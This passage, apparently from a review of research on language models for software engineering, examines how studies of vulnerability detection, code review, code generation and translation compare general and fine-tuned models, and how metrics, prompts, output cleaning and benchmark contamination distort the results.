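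F1 depends partly on how rare vulnerabilities are, so GPT-4's F1 of 29% is not necessarily worse than the 50.3% it scored with the basic prompt in Zhou and colleagues' test. With the recall and false-alarm rate from that test, GPT-4 would score only about 15% on a test set with 20 safe functions for each vulnerable one.

The specialised models also did better on the other tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly named the type of weakness in a vulnerable function 13% and 20% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% for the fine-tuned models. Neither GPT model produced a correct repair, while the specialised ones repaired 7% to 30% of the functions. But Fu and colleagues counted a repair as correct only if it was identical to the developers' patch, so a different fix that worked was counted as incorrect.

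The 94% looks less impressive given the data behind it. AIBugHunter had trained on other functions from BigVul, so it could learn the dataset's quirks, an advantage GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not have. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, cite an earlier check in which only 25% of the functions that BigVul labels as vulnerable really were. They also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in a widely used BigVul test set had exact copies in the training set. A high score may also require little understanding of code. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how many times each word appears in a function, and it did about as well as leading detectors on the popular datasets.

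Wrong labels can also lower a good detector's scores. If half of the functions labelled as vulnerable in a balanced test set are actually safe, a detector that makes no mistakes will have a measured recall of 50% and a measured accuracy of 75%. Zhou and colleagues labelled their functions by the same rule as BigVul, so their scores have this problem too.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. They labelled a function as vulnerable if it was the only one that a security fix had changed, or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. When they checked samples by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were correct. They also removed duplicates and tested models on code newer than the training data.

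StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion weights, had an F1 of 68.3% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul, but the same trained model scored 3.1% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised the PrimeVul score to only 18.1%, and when they limited its false-alarm rate to 0.5%, it missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions. PrimeVul's better labels probably explain only part of the drop, since the dataset also has newer test code, a smaller share of vulnerable functions and no duplicates.

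General models also did poorly on PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of functions. Each pair had a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which shared at least 80% of their text. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both functions correctly. GPT-4 got 12.9% of pairs right when told to reason step by step, below the 22.7% for random guessing.

GPT-4 gave both functions the same verdict in 79% of pairs, which earned it no credit. When its verdicts differed, it labelled both functions correctly about 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips, which suggests a slight ability to tell vulnerable code from repaired code. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-3.5's score from 6.2% to 1.2%, and the fine-tuned model called both functions safe in 91% of pairs.

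PrimeVul thus undermines Fu and colleagues' evidence for specialised models, but it provides no evidence for general ones. Neither kind of model was good enough to use on single functions with mostly correct labels.

### Code review

A code reviewer comments on a proposed change, and the developer then revises the code. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Engineering for Large Language Models-based Code Review Automation* (Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) tests GPT-3.5 on the revision step, giving it the submitted code and the reviewer's comment and asking for the revised code. The paper compares GPT-3.5 with CodeReviewer, a model built for code review, on about 13,000 changes in nine programming languages.

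Their main measure was exact match, the share of outputs identical to the developer's own revision. They also used CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that measures similarity in program structure as well as in text.

| Method | Exact match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 17.7% | 44.2% |
| GPT-3.5, three similar examples | 26.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 37.9% | 49.0% |
| CodeReviewer | 33.2% | 55.4% |

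Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about 6% of the available training examples more than doubled its exact-match score, moving it from below the specialised model, CodeReviewer, to above it. The ranking also depends on the measure, since CodeReviewer leads on CodeBLEU. As with code summaries, some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning the style of this dataset.

The reviewer's comment affected the results even more than fine-tuning did. On a second dataset, of Java functions, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 matched 22.2% of revisions with the comment and 6.0% without it. With three examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 fell from 19.8% to 9.0% without the comment, so prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were no comments. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because developers can improve most code in several ways. But the drop also suggests that much of the success in the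 main experiment came from the human reviewer, who had already decided what was wrong, which makes the model's task closer to repair than to judgement.

### Newer models and static scanners

Developers have long used static scanners, programs that search source code for dangerous patterns without running it. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) compared these scanners with language models on C, C++ and C# code from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. Four scanners checked 2,315 files. The researchers selected 114 files with alerts, inspected them by hand and confirmed 56 security issues. They asked three models to find and fix any issues in the same files.

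GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 56 issues, Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 and GPT-5 found 44. In October 2024, GPT-4o found 18 of 32 issues in an earlier selection. Most of those 32 were also among the 56, and on the 28 issues that came from the same part of the data, the newer models found 21 to 23. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from easier files.

The study cannot show whether models are better than scanners, since it counted only issues that at least one of the four scanners had flagged, and a model got no credit for finding a flaw they had all missed. Belozerov and colleagues also did not measure how often the models raised false alarms, and their prompt probably encouraged false alarms by telling the model that it "must find security issues". One file contained a single harmless line that printed a log message, and all three models reported several weaknesses in it.

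False alarms are now the main weakness in tests on single functions. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 150 functions, about half of them vulnerable. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the safe functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 43% of the safe ones. GPT-3.5 had made the opposite mistake of calling everything safe.

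A specialised model built by Dahiya and colleagues' own company did best, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and a recall of about 84%. If 2% of functions were vulnerable, about 15% of its flags would be correct, compared with about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Specialised training may reduce false alarms, but even the best model in this test would produce mostly false alarms on ordinary code.

### Agents that search a project and run code

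*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes agents that search a whole project, follow data from one function to another, and run code to test their suspicions. This gives them the context and the means of checking that single-function tests lack. The paper reports that Claude Code, a general coding agent, running the model GLM-5.3, succeeded on 84.5% of tasks in the CyberGym benchmark. The tasks are to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real projects, so an agent can see from a program's behaviour whether it has succeeded. The score does not measure how many unknown flaws an agent would find, or how often it would report one that does not exist.

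*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured recall and false alarms on whole projects. It compared two general agents, Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6), against four static scanners and five detectors that combine a language model with a purpose-built search procedure. The general agents had the highest recall on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. Li and colleagues also tested the purpose-built detectors with GPT-5.4, so older models alone do not explain those detectors' lower recall.

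Li and colleagues then ran the tools on 24 active open-source projects and examined 6,442 of the resulting warnings. They classified 5,896 (92%) as false, mostly by having Codex label the warnings and checking samples by hand. This figure combines all the tools, so it is not the rate for the agents alone. The rate of false warnings varied greatly between tools, and the lowest was 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java.

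Missing context remained a problem even at this scale. Li and colleagues traced 861 of the false warnings to tools that cut off the path from one function to another. In 3,734 cases, the tool misclassified the role of some point in the program, such as whether untrusted data could enter there. Some searches were also expensive or slow. Checking a single project cost up to $1,248 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one run with GPT-4 took more than three days.

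Scanners are cheaper, but they find only what their rules describe. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested detection on four website plugins with known flaws. The scanner Semgrep, with its standard rules, found none of these flaws but reported 19 other issues. A language model found three of the four, with a detection rate of at most 63%. Four plugins are too few for a general ranking, and better rules might have helped Semgrep.

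The scanner Semgrep, with its standard rules, found none of these flaws but reported 19 other issues. A language model found three of the four, with a detection rate of at most 63%. Four plugins are too few for a general ranking, and better rules might have helped Semgrep.

Developers can also have a scanner list suspicious code and a model discard the false alarms. According to the survey of earlier work in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), industrial systems of this kind remove most false alarms while keeping most real findings. General coding agents can also filter out most false alarms, but they may discard real vulnerabilities too. A discarded vulnerability is harder to notice than a false alarm, because a developer who never sees the warning has no reason to look at the code.

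## Comparing a prompted general model with a specialised one

When a paper reports that GPT-4 beat or lost to a fine-tuned model, the scores come from two complete set-ups. Each has its own model, prompt or training, number of attempts, program for extracting the code, and metric. A difference in any of these can determine which model scores higher.

### GPT-4 against 17 fine-tuned models

Shin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering or Fine-Tuning*, compared GPT-4 with 17 models they classed as fine-tuned. The tasks were to summarise functions in six languages, write Python functions from descriptions, and translate between Java and C#.

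The researchers tested GPT-4 with three kinds of prompt. The basic prompt was zero-shot, and the in-context prompt added three examples with similar inputs. For the task-specific prompt, the researchers looked at GPT-4's mistakes on small samples and wrote instructions to prevent them. They limited summaries to about 15 tokens, told GPT-4 to consider the required steps when writing a function, and gave it five examples for translation.

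Shin and colleagues copied the other models' scores from public leaderboards rather than running the models themselves. The table shows the highest leaderboard score for each measure. MBPP is a set of short Python problems written by crowd workers.

| Task and measure | Best leaderboard score | GPT-4, basic | GPT-4, in-context | GPT-4, task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, BLEU | 21.9 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 30.2 |
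| HumanEval, pass@1 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 64.6% | 74.4% |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 67.7% | 39.6% | 40.6% | 39.4% |
| Java to C#, exact match | 66.6% | 5.5% | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| C# to Java, exact match | 67.7% | 20.2% | 50.2% | 49.2% |
| C# to Java, BLEU | 80.9 | 63.1 | 84.1 | 81.3 |

Shin and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 with automated prompts does not consistently outperform fine-tuned models. The scores fit that conclusion, but several of the gaps between them have other explanations.

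### Attempts and test items

The best "fine-tuned" entry on both HumanEval and MBPP was CodeT, a method that prompts a model many times rather than fine-tuning it, applied to OpenAI's code-davinci-002. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had the model write 100 answers and a set of tests for each problem. They ran every answer on every test and grouped the answers that passed the same tests. They scored each group by multiplying its number of answers by the number of tests its answers passed, then submitted an answer from the highest-scoring group.

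GPT-4 had one attempt per problem. When code-davinci-002 was also limited to a single answer, it solved 47.0% of HumanEval and 58.1% of MBPP. Against those figures, GPT-4's lead on HumanEval with the basic prompt grows from 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, and its deficit on MBPP shrinks from 28.1 to 18.5. Extra attempts favour the model that gets them, provided it has some way to choose among the answers.

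The test items differed too. CodeT's MBPP score covers 427 problems from a cleaned version of the set, while GPT-4's covers 500. Removing unclear problems usually raises a score, so this probably favoured CodeT. On HumanEval, Chen, Zhang and colleagues deleted the sample inputs and outputs from the problem descriptions, which made CodeT's task harder.

A small sample can make either model look better by chance. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, found that researchers typically tested ChatGPT on a random sample and its rivals on the whole benchmark. The remedy is to score both models on the same items, as Zhou and colleagues did when they rescored CodeBERT on the half of their test set that they had used for GPT-4.

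### Information in the input

The MBPP score of about 40% for GPT-4 in Shin and colleagues' study looks wrong. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) reports 80.0% for GPT-4 on 500 MBPP problems with a few-shot prompt. A difference between versions of GPT-4 is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two papers' HumanEval scores are much closer, at 84.1% in *DeepSeek-Coder* and up to 74.4% in Shin and colleagues' study.

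Function names might affect how a prompted model scores on HumanEval and MBPP. Each HumanEval problem includes the first line of the function, which gives its name. An MBPP description is a sentence or two of plain English, and the tests may call the function by a name that the description doesn't mention. If the tests call `remove_char` and the model names its function `delete_character`, correct code fails. Chen, Zhang and colleagues added the first line to each MBPP problem, but the prompts that Shin and colleagues published have a place only for the description.

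Shin and colleagues instead blame errors in GPT-4's code, such as missing steps and loops that run one time too many. GPT-4 presumably also made such errors on HumanEval, where it scored about 30 points higher. Whatever the cause, the MBPP result is poor evidence for fine-tuning. Withholding information from one model lowers its score, which can look like a lack of ability.

### Tuning effort

Trying many settings and reporting the best one raises a score, especially if the trials use the test problems. Shin and colleagues chose their task-specific prompt for HumanEval by comparing five candidates on 50 of its 164 test problems. On the full set, the chosen prompt scored 4.9 percentage points higher than the basic prompt, a difference of eight problems. For MBPP, they chose the prompt using separate training problems, and it did no better than the basic one.

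Comparisons can also favour fine-tuned models. *One Model, Many Skills* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned code models outperformed much larger general models at analysing code. But its main comparison takes the best fine-tuned scores across four small models and several training methods, and tests the large models only with zero-shot prompts. The result is useful to someone choosing between a fine-tuned small model and an untuned large one, but it doesn't show how well the large models could have done with examples in the prompt or with fine-tuning.

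A fairer comparison gives both sides a similar budget for trying settings and keeps the test data out of those trials.

### Output cleaning

In *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format*, Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024) measured how much scores depend on separating code from the surrounding explanations. They tested 11 open models on 3,820 translations between five programming languages. When they compiled the raw replies, an average of 4.9% passed the tests. Extracting the text between code markers raised this to 21.0%, and also instructing the models to use those markers raised it to 31.9%.

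The ranking changed as well. WizardCoder Python 34B scored 0% on raw replies but came first, with 43.9%, when the instruction and extraction were both used. Mixtral 8x7B scored 35.6% with extraction alone but 0% when the instruction was added, because it opened a second code block and the extraction program searched in the wrong place.

Careless cleaning of model output therefore usually hurts chat models that add explanations to their code, and favours models that return only code, including many fine-tuned for one task. But a cleaning program written for one model can also greatly lower another model's score.

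Wang, Sun and colleagues saw an even larger effect when GPT-4o translated Python functions into Java. In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024), the model scored 0 with no example and 77.6% with one. Without an example, it tended to return a whole Java class where the tests expected a single function.

### Cost

More requests and larger models usually improve results, so a comparison that ignores cost favours the more expensive approach. Shin and colleagues spent about $1,500 on GPT-4 for roughly 166,000 answers (three prompts for each of 55,225 test items), or about one cent per answer. That is cheap for a few hundred functions but adds up for a company that wants to check millions.

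Counting only the cost of running the models favours the fine-tuned model, because it leaves out the labelled examples, computing time and expertise used to fine-tune it. Which option is cheaper overall depends on how many answers the user needs.

### Correct answers in an unfamiliar style

A small example shows how text-overlap measures can favour a faulty program over a correct one. Suppose the reference answer for adding up a list of prices is:

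```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

One model writes a shorter function that does the same thing:

```python
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

A second model copies the reference but writes `result -= p`, so for prices of 2 and 3 it returns −5.

If each word, number and symbol is one token, 16 of the 18 pairs of adjacent tokens in the faulty function match the reference, compared with 5 of the 10 in the correct function. BLEU also penalises the correct function for being shorter than the reference, so it scores the faulty function higher, even though only the correct function would pass a unit test.

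As with code summaries, this favours fine-tuned models, which have learned the dataset's style. In the Java-to-C# test, 647 of the 1,000 reference translations contained the C# keywords `virtual` or `override`, which control whether and how one class replaces another's methods. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 never wrote `virtual` and wrote `override` in only 48 translations. Even if its translations had otherwise matched the references, its exact-match score could not have exceeded about 40%.

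These keywords can matter elsewhere in a program, but leaving them out usually doesn't change what the method computes. Adding three examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's exact-match score from 5.5% to 34.1%, which suggests that many of its earlier mismatches came from not following the dataset's conventions. The 15-token limit likewise helped raise the average BLEU score for summaries by seven points.

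Comparisons of newer models have the same problem. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) tested models on writing code for driving scenarios, and most of the open models appeared to outperform GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on its text-based measures. Without a check of what the scenarios did, that ranking may reflect style more than ability.

### When people steer the model

Shin and colleagues also asked 27 graduate students and 10 industry professionals to work with GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The 18 problems, six per task, came from projects started after GPT-4's stated training cutoff. Participants wrote their own first prompt and kept asking for changes until they were satisfied or had spent five minutes on the problem. About 12 people attempted each problem.

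| BLEU score | Basic prompt | Task-specific prompt | Conversation, average | Conversation, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 35.8 | 40.0 | 36.2 | 55.8 |
| Generation | 57.3 | 50.9 | 53.2 | 69.2 |
| Translation | 52.1 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 83.3 |

According to the paper's summary, conversation improved the results by 15.8, 18.3 and 16.1 points. These figures are the differences between the highest-scoring conversations and the task-specific prompt. Identifying those conversations requires the reference answers, which a developer would not have. On translation, the average conversation was 0.3 points better than the best automated prompt, and on the other two tasks it was about four points worse.

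The participants thought the conversations helped. The share who rated GPT-4's answers as good or better rose from 83.8% for the first attempt to 94.6% at the end. BLEU may have missed real improvements, since participants asked for things like more readable code, which the reference answers did not necessarily have.

Some of the improvement came from information that the automated prompts did not include. For code generation, their most effective requests added context, such as a description of the surrounding class and its other methods. A fair comparison would give the fine-tuned models the same information and take the person's time into account.

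### Why open models can isolate the effect of code training

Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much code training improved GPT-4, because OpenAI does not offer a version trained without code. With an open model, whose weights are public, researchers can train one copy on code, leave another unchanged, and test both the same way. Some developers also release a general model and a code model from the same family.

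In *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2026) evaluated five such pairs on four tasks: detecting vulnerabilities, rating their severity, rating how hard they are to exploit, and repairing them. They fine-tuned each model and also tested it with zero-shot and few-shot prompts. The table gives F1 scores for detection, with the general model first in each pair.

| General model / code model | Fine-tuned | Zero-shot |
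|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B / CodeLlama 7B | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.76 |
| Gemma 7B / CodeGemma 7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B / Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B / Codestral 22B | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B / DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.93 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.65 |

Fine-tuning raised the average detection score from 0.58 to 0.76. Sultana and colleagues write that fine-tuning did best across all tasks and models, but CodeLlama scored slightly higher with a zero-shot prompt than after fine-tuning. One of their tables shows Gemma and CodeGemma doing better with a few-shot prompt than after fine-tuning, though the averages in another table contradict those few-shot scores.

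Training on code gave no clear advantage. Across detecting flaws and the two rating tasks, the code model led in 8 of 15 comparisons with fine-tuning and in about half of the 30 comparisons without fine-tuning. General models did best at few-shot detection, where they led in at least four of the five pairs. Code models led in all five pairs when rating how hard a flaw is to exploit with few-shot prompts.

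The pairs are not all closely matched. Codestral is three times the size of Mistral, and DeepSeek R1 came out more than a year after the code model it was compared with. The two Qwen models are the closest match because they have the same size and release date. The Qwen code model detected vulnerabilities better than the general one after fine-tuning, but much worse with a zero-shot prompt.

The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting was uneven too. Sultana and colleagues fine-tuned the basic version of each model but prompted a version trained to follow instructions. They also kept the developers' notes on each code change in the fine-tuning data but removed them from the prompts. Developers may state in these notes that a change fixes a security flaw, so keeping them only in the fine-tuning data probably favoured fine-tuning.

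For repair, whether fine-tuning beat few-shot prompting depended on the metric, and nobody ran the repairs to see which worked. Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 scored higher than the prompted model on ROUGE-L (0.53 versus 0.27) but lower on CodeBLEU (0.19 versus 0.37).

Fine-tuning has also been tested on languages with almost no public code, which general models have had little chance to learn. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compared methods on the same open models and found that fine-tuning beat putting examples in the prompt. Fine-tuned open models were also competitive with commercial models that had examples or retrieved documents in their prompts. Scores were still low. A fine-tuned Qwen 3 model with 32 billion weights solved 23.6% of HumanEval in Gleam, a small language.

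Continuing the pre-training usually worked even better, probably because it can use whole code files and documentation. Fine-tuning needs descriptions paired with matching code, which are scarce for such languages.

### Useful service, better kind of model, or better method

Papers often move between three claims. One is that a service is useful, for example that GPT-4 can help a team translate its Java code. Testing this requires tasks like the team's own, a measure of whether the results are good enough, and the full cost, including the time people spend correcting mistakes. The team does not need to know how OpenAI trained the model.

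Another claim is that one kind of model is better than another, for example that general models are better than code models. Showing this requires comparing several models of each kind, matched in size, age and training effort, using the same inputs and measures. If GPT-4 beats CodeBERT, that is not enough to show it, because the two models differ in almost everything.

The last claim is that a new method improves on the model alone. To test this, researchers have to run the same version of the model with and without the method, and allow a similar number of requests in both cases. If the method has several parts, they also need to remove them one at a time.

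Unless a method is compared with a plain prompt to the same model, it can get credit for gains that came from using a newer model. AgentCoder is a system in which a model writes code, writes tests, runs them and revises the code. Wang and colleagues report that it solved 96.3% of HumanEval with GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved 90.4% with a plain prompt, so AgentCoder added about six points. Comparing it with OpenAI's published 48.1% for GPT-3.5 would have suggested a gain of about 48. When it didn't run the tests and revise the code, AgentCoder solved 87.8%, slightly less than the plain prompt, so its benefit came from the feedback.

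The problem is harder to spot when a provider changes a service without renaming it. In *Breaking the Silence*, Sallou, Durieux and Panichella (2024) warn that researchers who build on earlier work may be unable to tell whether an improvement comes from their own contribution or from changes to the closed model. Copying a baseline score from last year's paper is therefore risky, even if both studies used a model called "GPT-4". Researchers need to rerun the baseline at the same time as the new method.

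*How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) compares a simple prompt, followed by up to five rounds of corrections, with four specialised tools that write unit tests. Researchers had originally evaluated the tools with older models such as GPT-3.5, but this study ran both the tools and the prompt with GPT-4o mini on six Java projects. Tests from the simple prompt ran 50.0% of the projects' lines, compared with 42.4% for HITS, the best of the tools, and the prompt used about half as many requests as HITS.

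The result was similar with Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. It does not prove that the tools once helped and then became obsolete, because Konstantinou and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with GPT-3.5, and they tested whole projects, whereas earlier studies tested selected classes. Separating the effect of the model from that of the method requires testing both the old and new models with and without the method.

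A prompting method can help one model and harm another. In tests by Wang and colleagues, asking GPT-4o to criticise and correct its own summaries of Java code raised their average rating from 4.14 to 4.42 out of 5. The same method lowered the average for o1-mini, a model that already reasons before answering, from 4.23 to 3.76.

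## Test problems the model may already have seen

A model that trained on a test problem and its solution can score well without being able to solve similar new problems. Researchers call this overlap between training and test data contamination. It can distort a comparison of two models even when they get the same inputs and number of attempts and are scored with the same measures, because only one of them may have seen the answers.

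### How solutions reach the training data

Code benchmarks usually come from the same public projects that companies use to train models. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six benchmarks made from real bugs. For each, at least 85% of the source projects were in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models.

A model's training data can contain the solution to a benchmark problem even if it excludes the benchmark's own files. One problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from Python projects, comes from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix changes the end of one line from `= 1` to `= right`. Astropy's developers made this change in the library itself, so a company that trains on a recent copy will include the answer even if it filters out the benchmark. Release notes and online discussions can also reveal the fix.

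Newer models have had more chances to see the solutions to a fixed set of problems. Wu and colleagues note that most of the fixes in the two benchmarks they studied most closely date from before 2023, while nearly all leading models except GPT-4 were trained on data from 2024 or later. Some of the apparent progress from one model to the next could come from having seen the solutions in training.

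A company could search its training data and largely settle whether it contains the test problems, but few publish the data or the results of such a search. Outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, which usually has other possible explanations. Some companies don't publish the training cutoff, the date of the newest training data. For their models, Wu and colleagues assumed a cutoff three months before release.

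### Benchmark data typed into ChatGPT

Researchers can also leak test data themselves by typing it into a chat service that trains on its users' conversations. Balloccu and colleagues measured how often this happened with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They searched scholarly databases and conference proceedings for papers from late November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to early October 2023. They found 255 papers and excluded 43 that were either opinion pieces that barely tested ChatGPT or papers with no evaluation. Of the remaining 212, 70 were peer-reviewed and 142 were preprints.

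OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from ChatGPT's website but not on data sent through the API. Balloccu and colleagues therefore counted benchmark data as leaked if researchers had entered it through the website. Researchers had done so for 90 papers (42%), exposing about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. For more than half of the datasets, they had exposed over 95% of the data or of the part they used, such as the test set.

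Most of these papers appeared before OpenAI released the ChatGPT API in March 2023. Sobania and colleagues' QuixBugs experiment also dates from that period.

"Leaked" here means that OpenAI was allowed to train on the data, not necessarily that it did. Users could opt out, although Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the researchers had. They also cite a study in which ChatGPT improved, after updates, on benchmarks it had already been exposed to, but the updates may have made the model better overall. Only one dataset in their breakdown by task concerned programming, so the review is weak evidence about code benchmarks.

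The review also recorded how the papers evaluated the models:

| Share of papers that | Peer-reviewed | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| compared ChatGPT with no open model or other method | 43% | 50% |
| compared it with others on different amounts of data | 49% | 38% |
| gave the model version or the period of access | 40% | 23% |

By these counts, only 23 of the 212 papers compared ChatGPT with another method on the same data. If a paper doesn't give the model version or the test date, readers also cannot tell whether the test took place before or after the test data leaked.

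### Problems newer than the model

One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 dated problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. Codestral, a code model, solved 36.5% of the problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. On problems from the contest site LeetCode, a DeepSeek model with 33 billion weights solved about 60% of those published in May 2023 and about 0% of those published in September, the month the model was released.

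Harder problems alone are unlikely to explain such a drop, because GPT-4 Turbo, the Claude 3 models and Gemini Pro showed no drastic change over the same period. All the models' scores were fairly stable on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, so the contamination may have been mostly limited to LeetCode.

Monthly scores are also noisy, since LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month. A new problem can closely resemble an old one, so a model may still benefit from having seen the old solution. The method works for bugs as well as contest problems, and the LIBRO study, on writing tests from bug reports, used recent bugs as a check. But researchers have to keep collecting new problems, because a problem is no longer new once a model has trained on it.

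### Finishing a truncated test item

Another method is to give the model the first part of a test item, ask for the rest, and compare the answer with the original. A long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation, especially if it includes arbitrary details such as the wording of a comment.

A model may have seen a test problem even if its output doesn't match the benchmark's text. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some services filter out text that closely copies their training data, and that a model can benefit from having seen a problem without being able to recite it. A short match is also inconclusive, because a simple bug may have only one natural fix, which a model could write without having seen the problem.

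*BloomAPR* (2025) tested repair systems on Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs that Xia and Zhang used. The systems produced patches that passed the tests for 54% to 83% of the bugs, but only 6% to 23% of their repairs exactly matched the developers' fixes. Exact copying therefore cannot account for most of the successful repairs, though the models may still have learned from the developers' fixes. The paper does not treat these results as proof of memorisation.

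In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a more gradual version of this test on SWE-bench Verified. They split each problem description into pieces and revealed them one at a time, from general to specific, to models without access to the project's code. Human experts then looked for correct details that the models had not yet been given. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of the problems and recalled part of the fix or its tests for more than 18%.

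The lower figure is better evidence that the models had seen the particular problems, because many of the other details were names of files or functions, which a model could know from general familiarity with the project. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) found in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that models could name the faulty file from the problem description alone with up to 76% accuracy. A developer who knew the project well could probably name many of the files too.

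### Renamed and rewritten code

If a model relies on having seen a project, changing the project's appearance should lower its score even if the code still does the same thing. Chen, Yang and colleagues made four kinds of changes to SWE-bench Verified:

- They reworded the problem descriptions.
- They renamed the project's own files, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`.
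- They reordered the definitions within files.
- They rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behaviour.

For the last two, they ran the tests to confirm that the changes had neither broken anything nor fixed the bug.

With all four changes, the share of problems solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points for four models. GPT-5.4-mini's share, for example, fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. The largest drop, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came from a test on only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of recall, so it is not comparable with the others. Renaming had the largest effect of the four changes, and on its own lowered the scores of the three models tested on the full set by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the descriptions did not change the scores of two of these models.

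Unusual names might make any code harder to understand, whether or not the model had seen it. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues made the same changes to 110 problems dating from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.3% of them, or about 19, both with and without the changes. This supports the idea that the model had relied on familiarity, but a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five problems, and chance could have hidden it.

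Renaming can also miss contamination, because a model may still recognise a problem from its structure. On one problem from the web framework Django, an agent took 217 actions after the changes, up from 37, but produced the same patch. It may have worked out the solution from the unfamiliar code, or recalled it once it found the right place.

Sallou and colleagues tried a smaller version of this test on two faulty Java methods from Defects4J. They asked ChatGPT to write tests for each method, then removed the method's documentation, renamed the method and its inputs with ordinary English words, and asked again. For one method, ChatGPT's original tests covered 71% of the branches, but none of the new tests compiled. For the other, coverage did not change significantly. The missing documentation may explain part of the first result.

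### Looking up the training data

When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it directly. Wu and colleagues searched The Stack v2 and found 78.9% of the fixes from SWE-bench Verified and 71.8% of those from Defects4J. But a simple text search can miss reworded copies, and finding a fix does not show that the model learned it.

For closed models, Wu and colleagues' tool, BenchChecker, replaces the search with two steps. The first step estimates whether the model trained on a project. BenchChecker takes passages that recur in the project, cuts each off just before a rare word that is hard to guess from the context, and has the model continue. If the model produces the missing words more often than expected by chance, BenchChecker treats the project as part of the training data. The second step checks whether the last public version of the project before the model's training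 cutoff contains the benchmark's fix.

In a test on StarCoder2, whose training data is public, BenchChecker flagged 98% of the SWE-bench Verified problems whose fixes were in the data and 9% of those whose fixes were not. It can miss a fix that developers removed or heavily rewrote before the cutoff, and it does not look for solutions in online discussions.

Wu and colleagues found that every closed model they tested appeared to have been trained on all the projects in SWE-bench Verified. When they removed the flagged problems and recalculated the published scores, the best result for GPT-4 fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, a relative drop of 42.5%. The score for Doubao-Seed, a model from May 2025, fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, a relative drop of 5.2%, and for GPT-5 the drop was 10.3%.

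Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models depend less on having seen the fixes. Relative drops exaggerate this trend, because the same loss in points is a smaller fraction of a higher score, but the drop in percentage points also shrank, from 9.5 for GPT-4 to 4.1 for Doubao-Seed. The remaining problems may also be harder for reasons other than contamination, because BenchChecker leaves in problems whose fixes developers later replaced, and these may come from more complicated parts of a project.

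### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. The model must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and in 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers of leading models then used it as a standard measure of coding ability.

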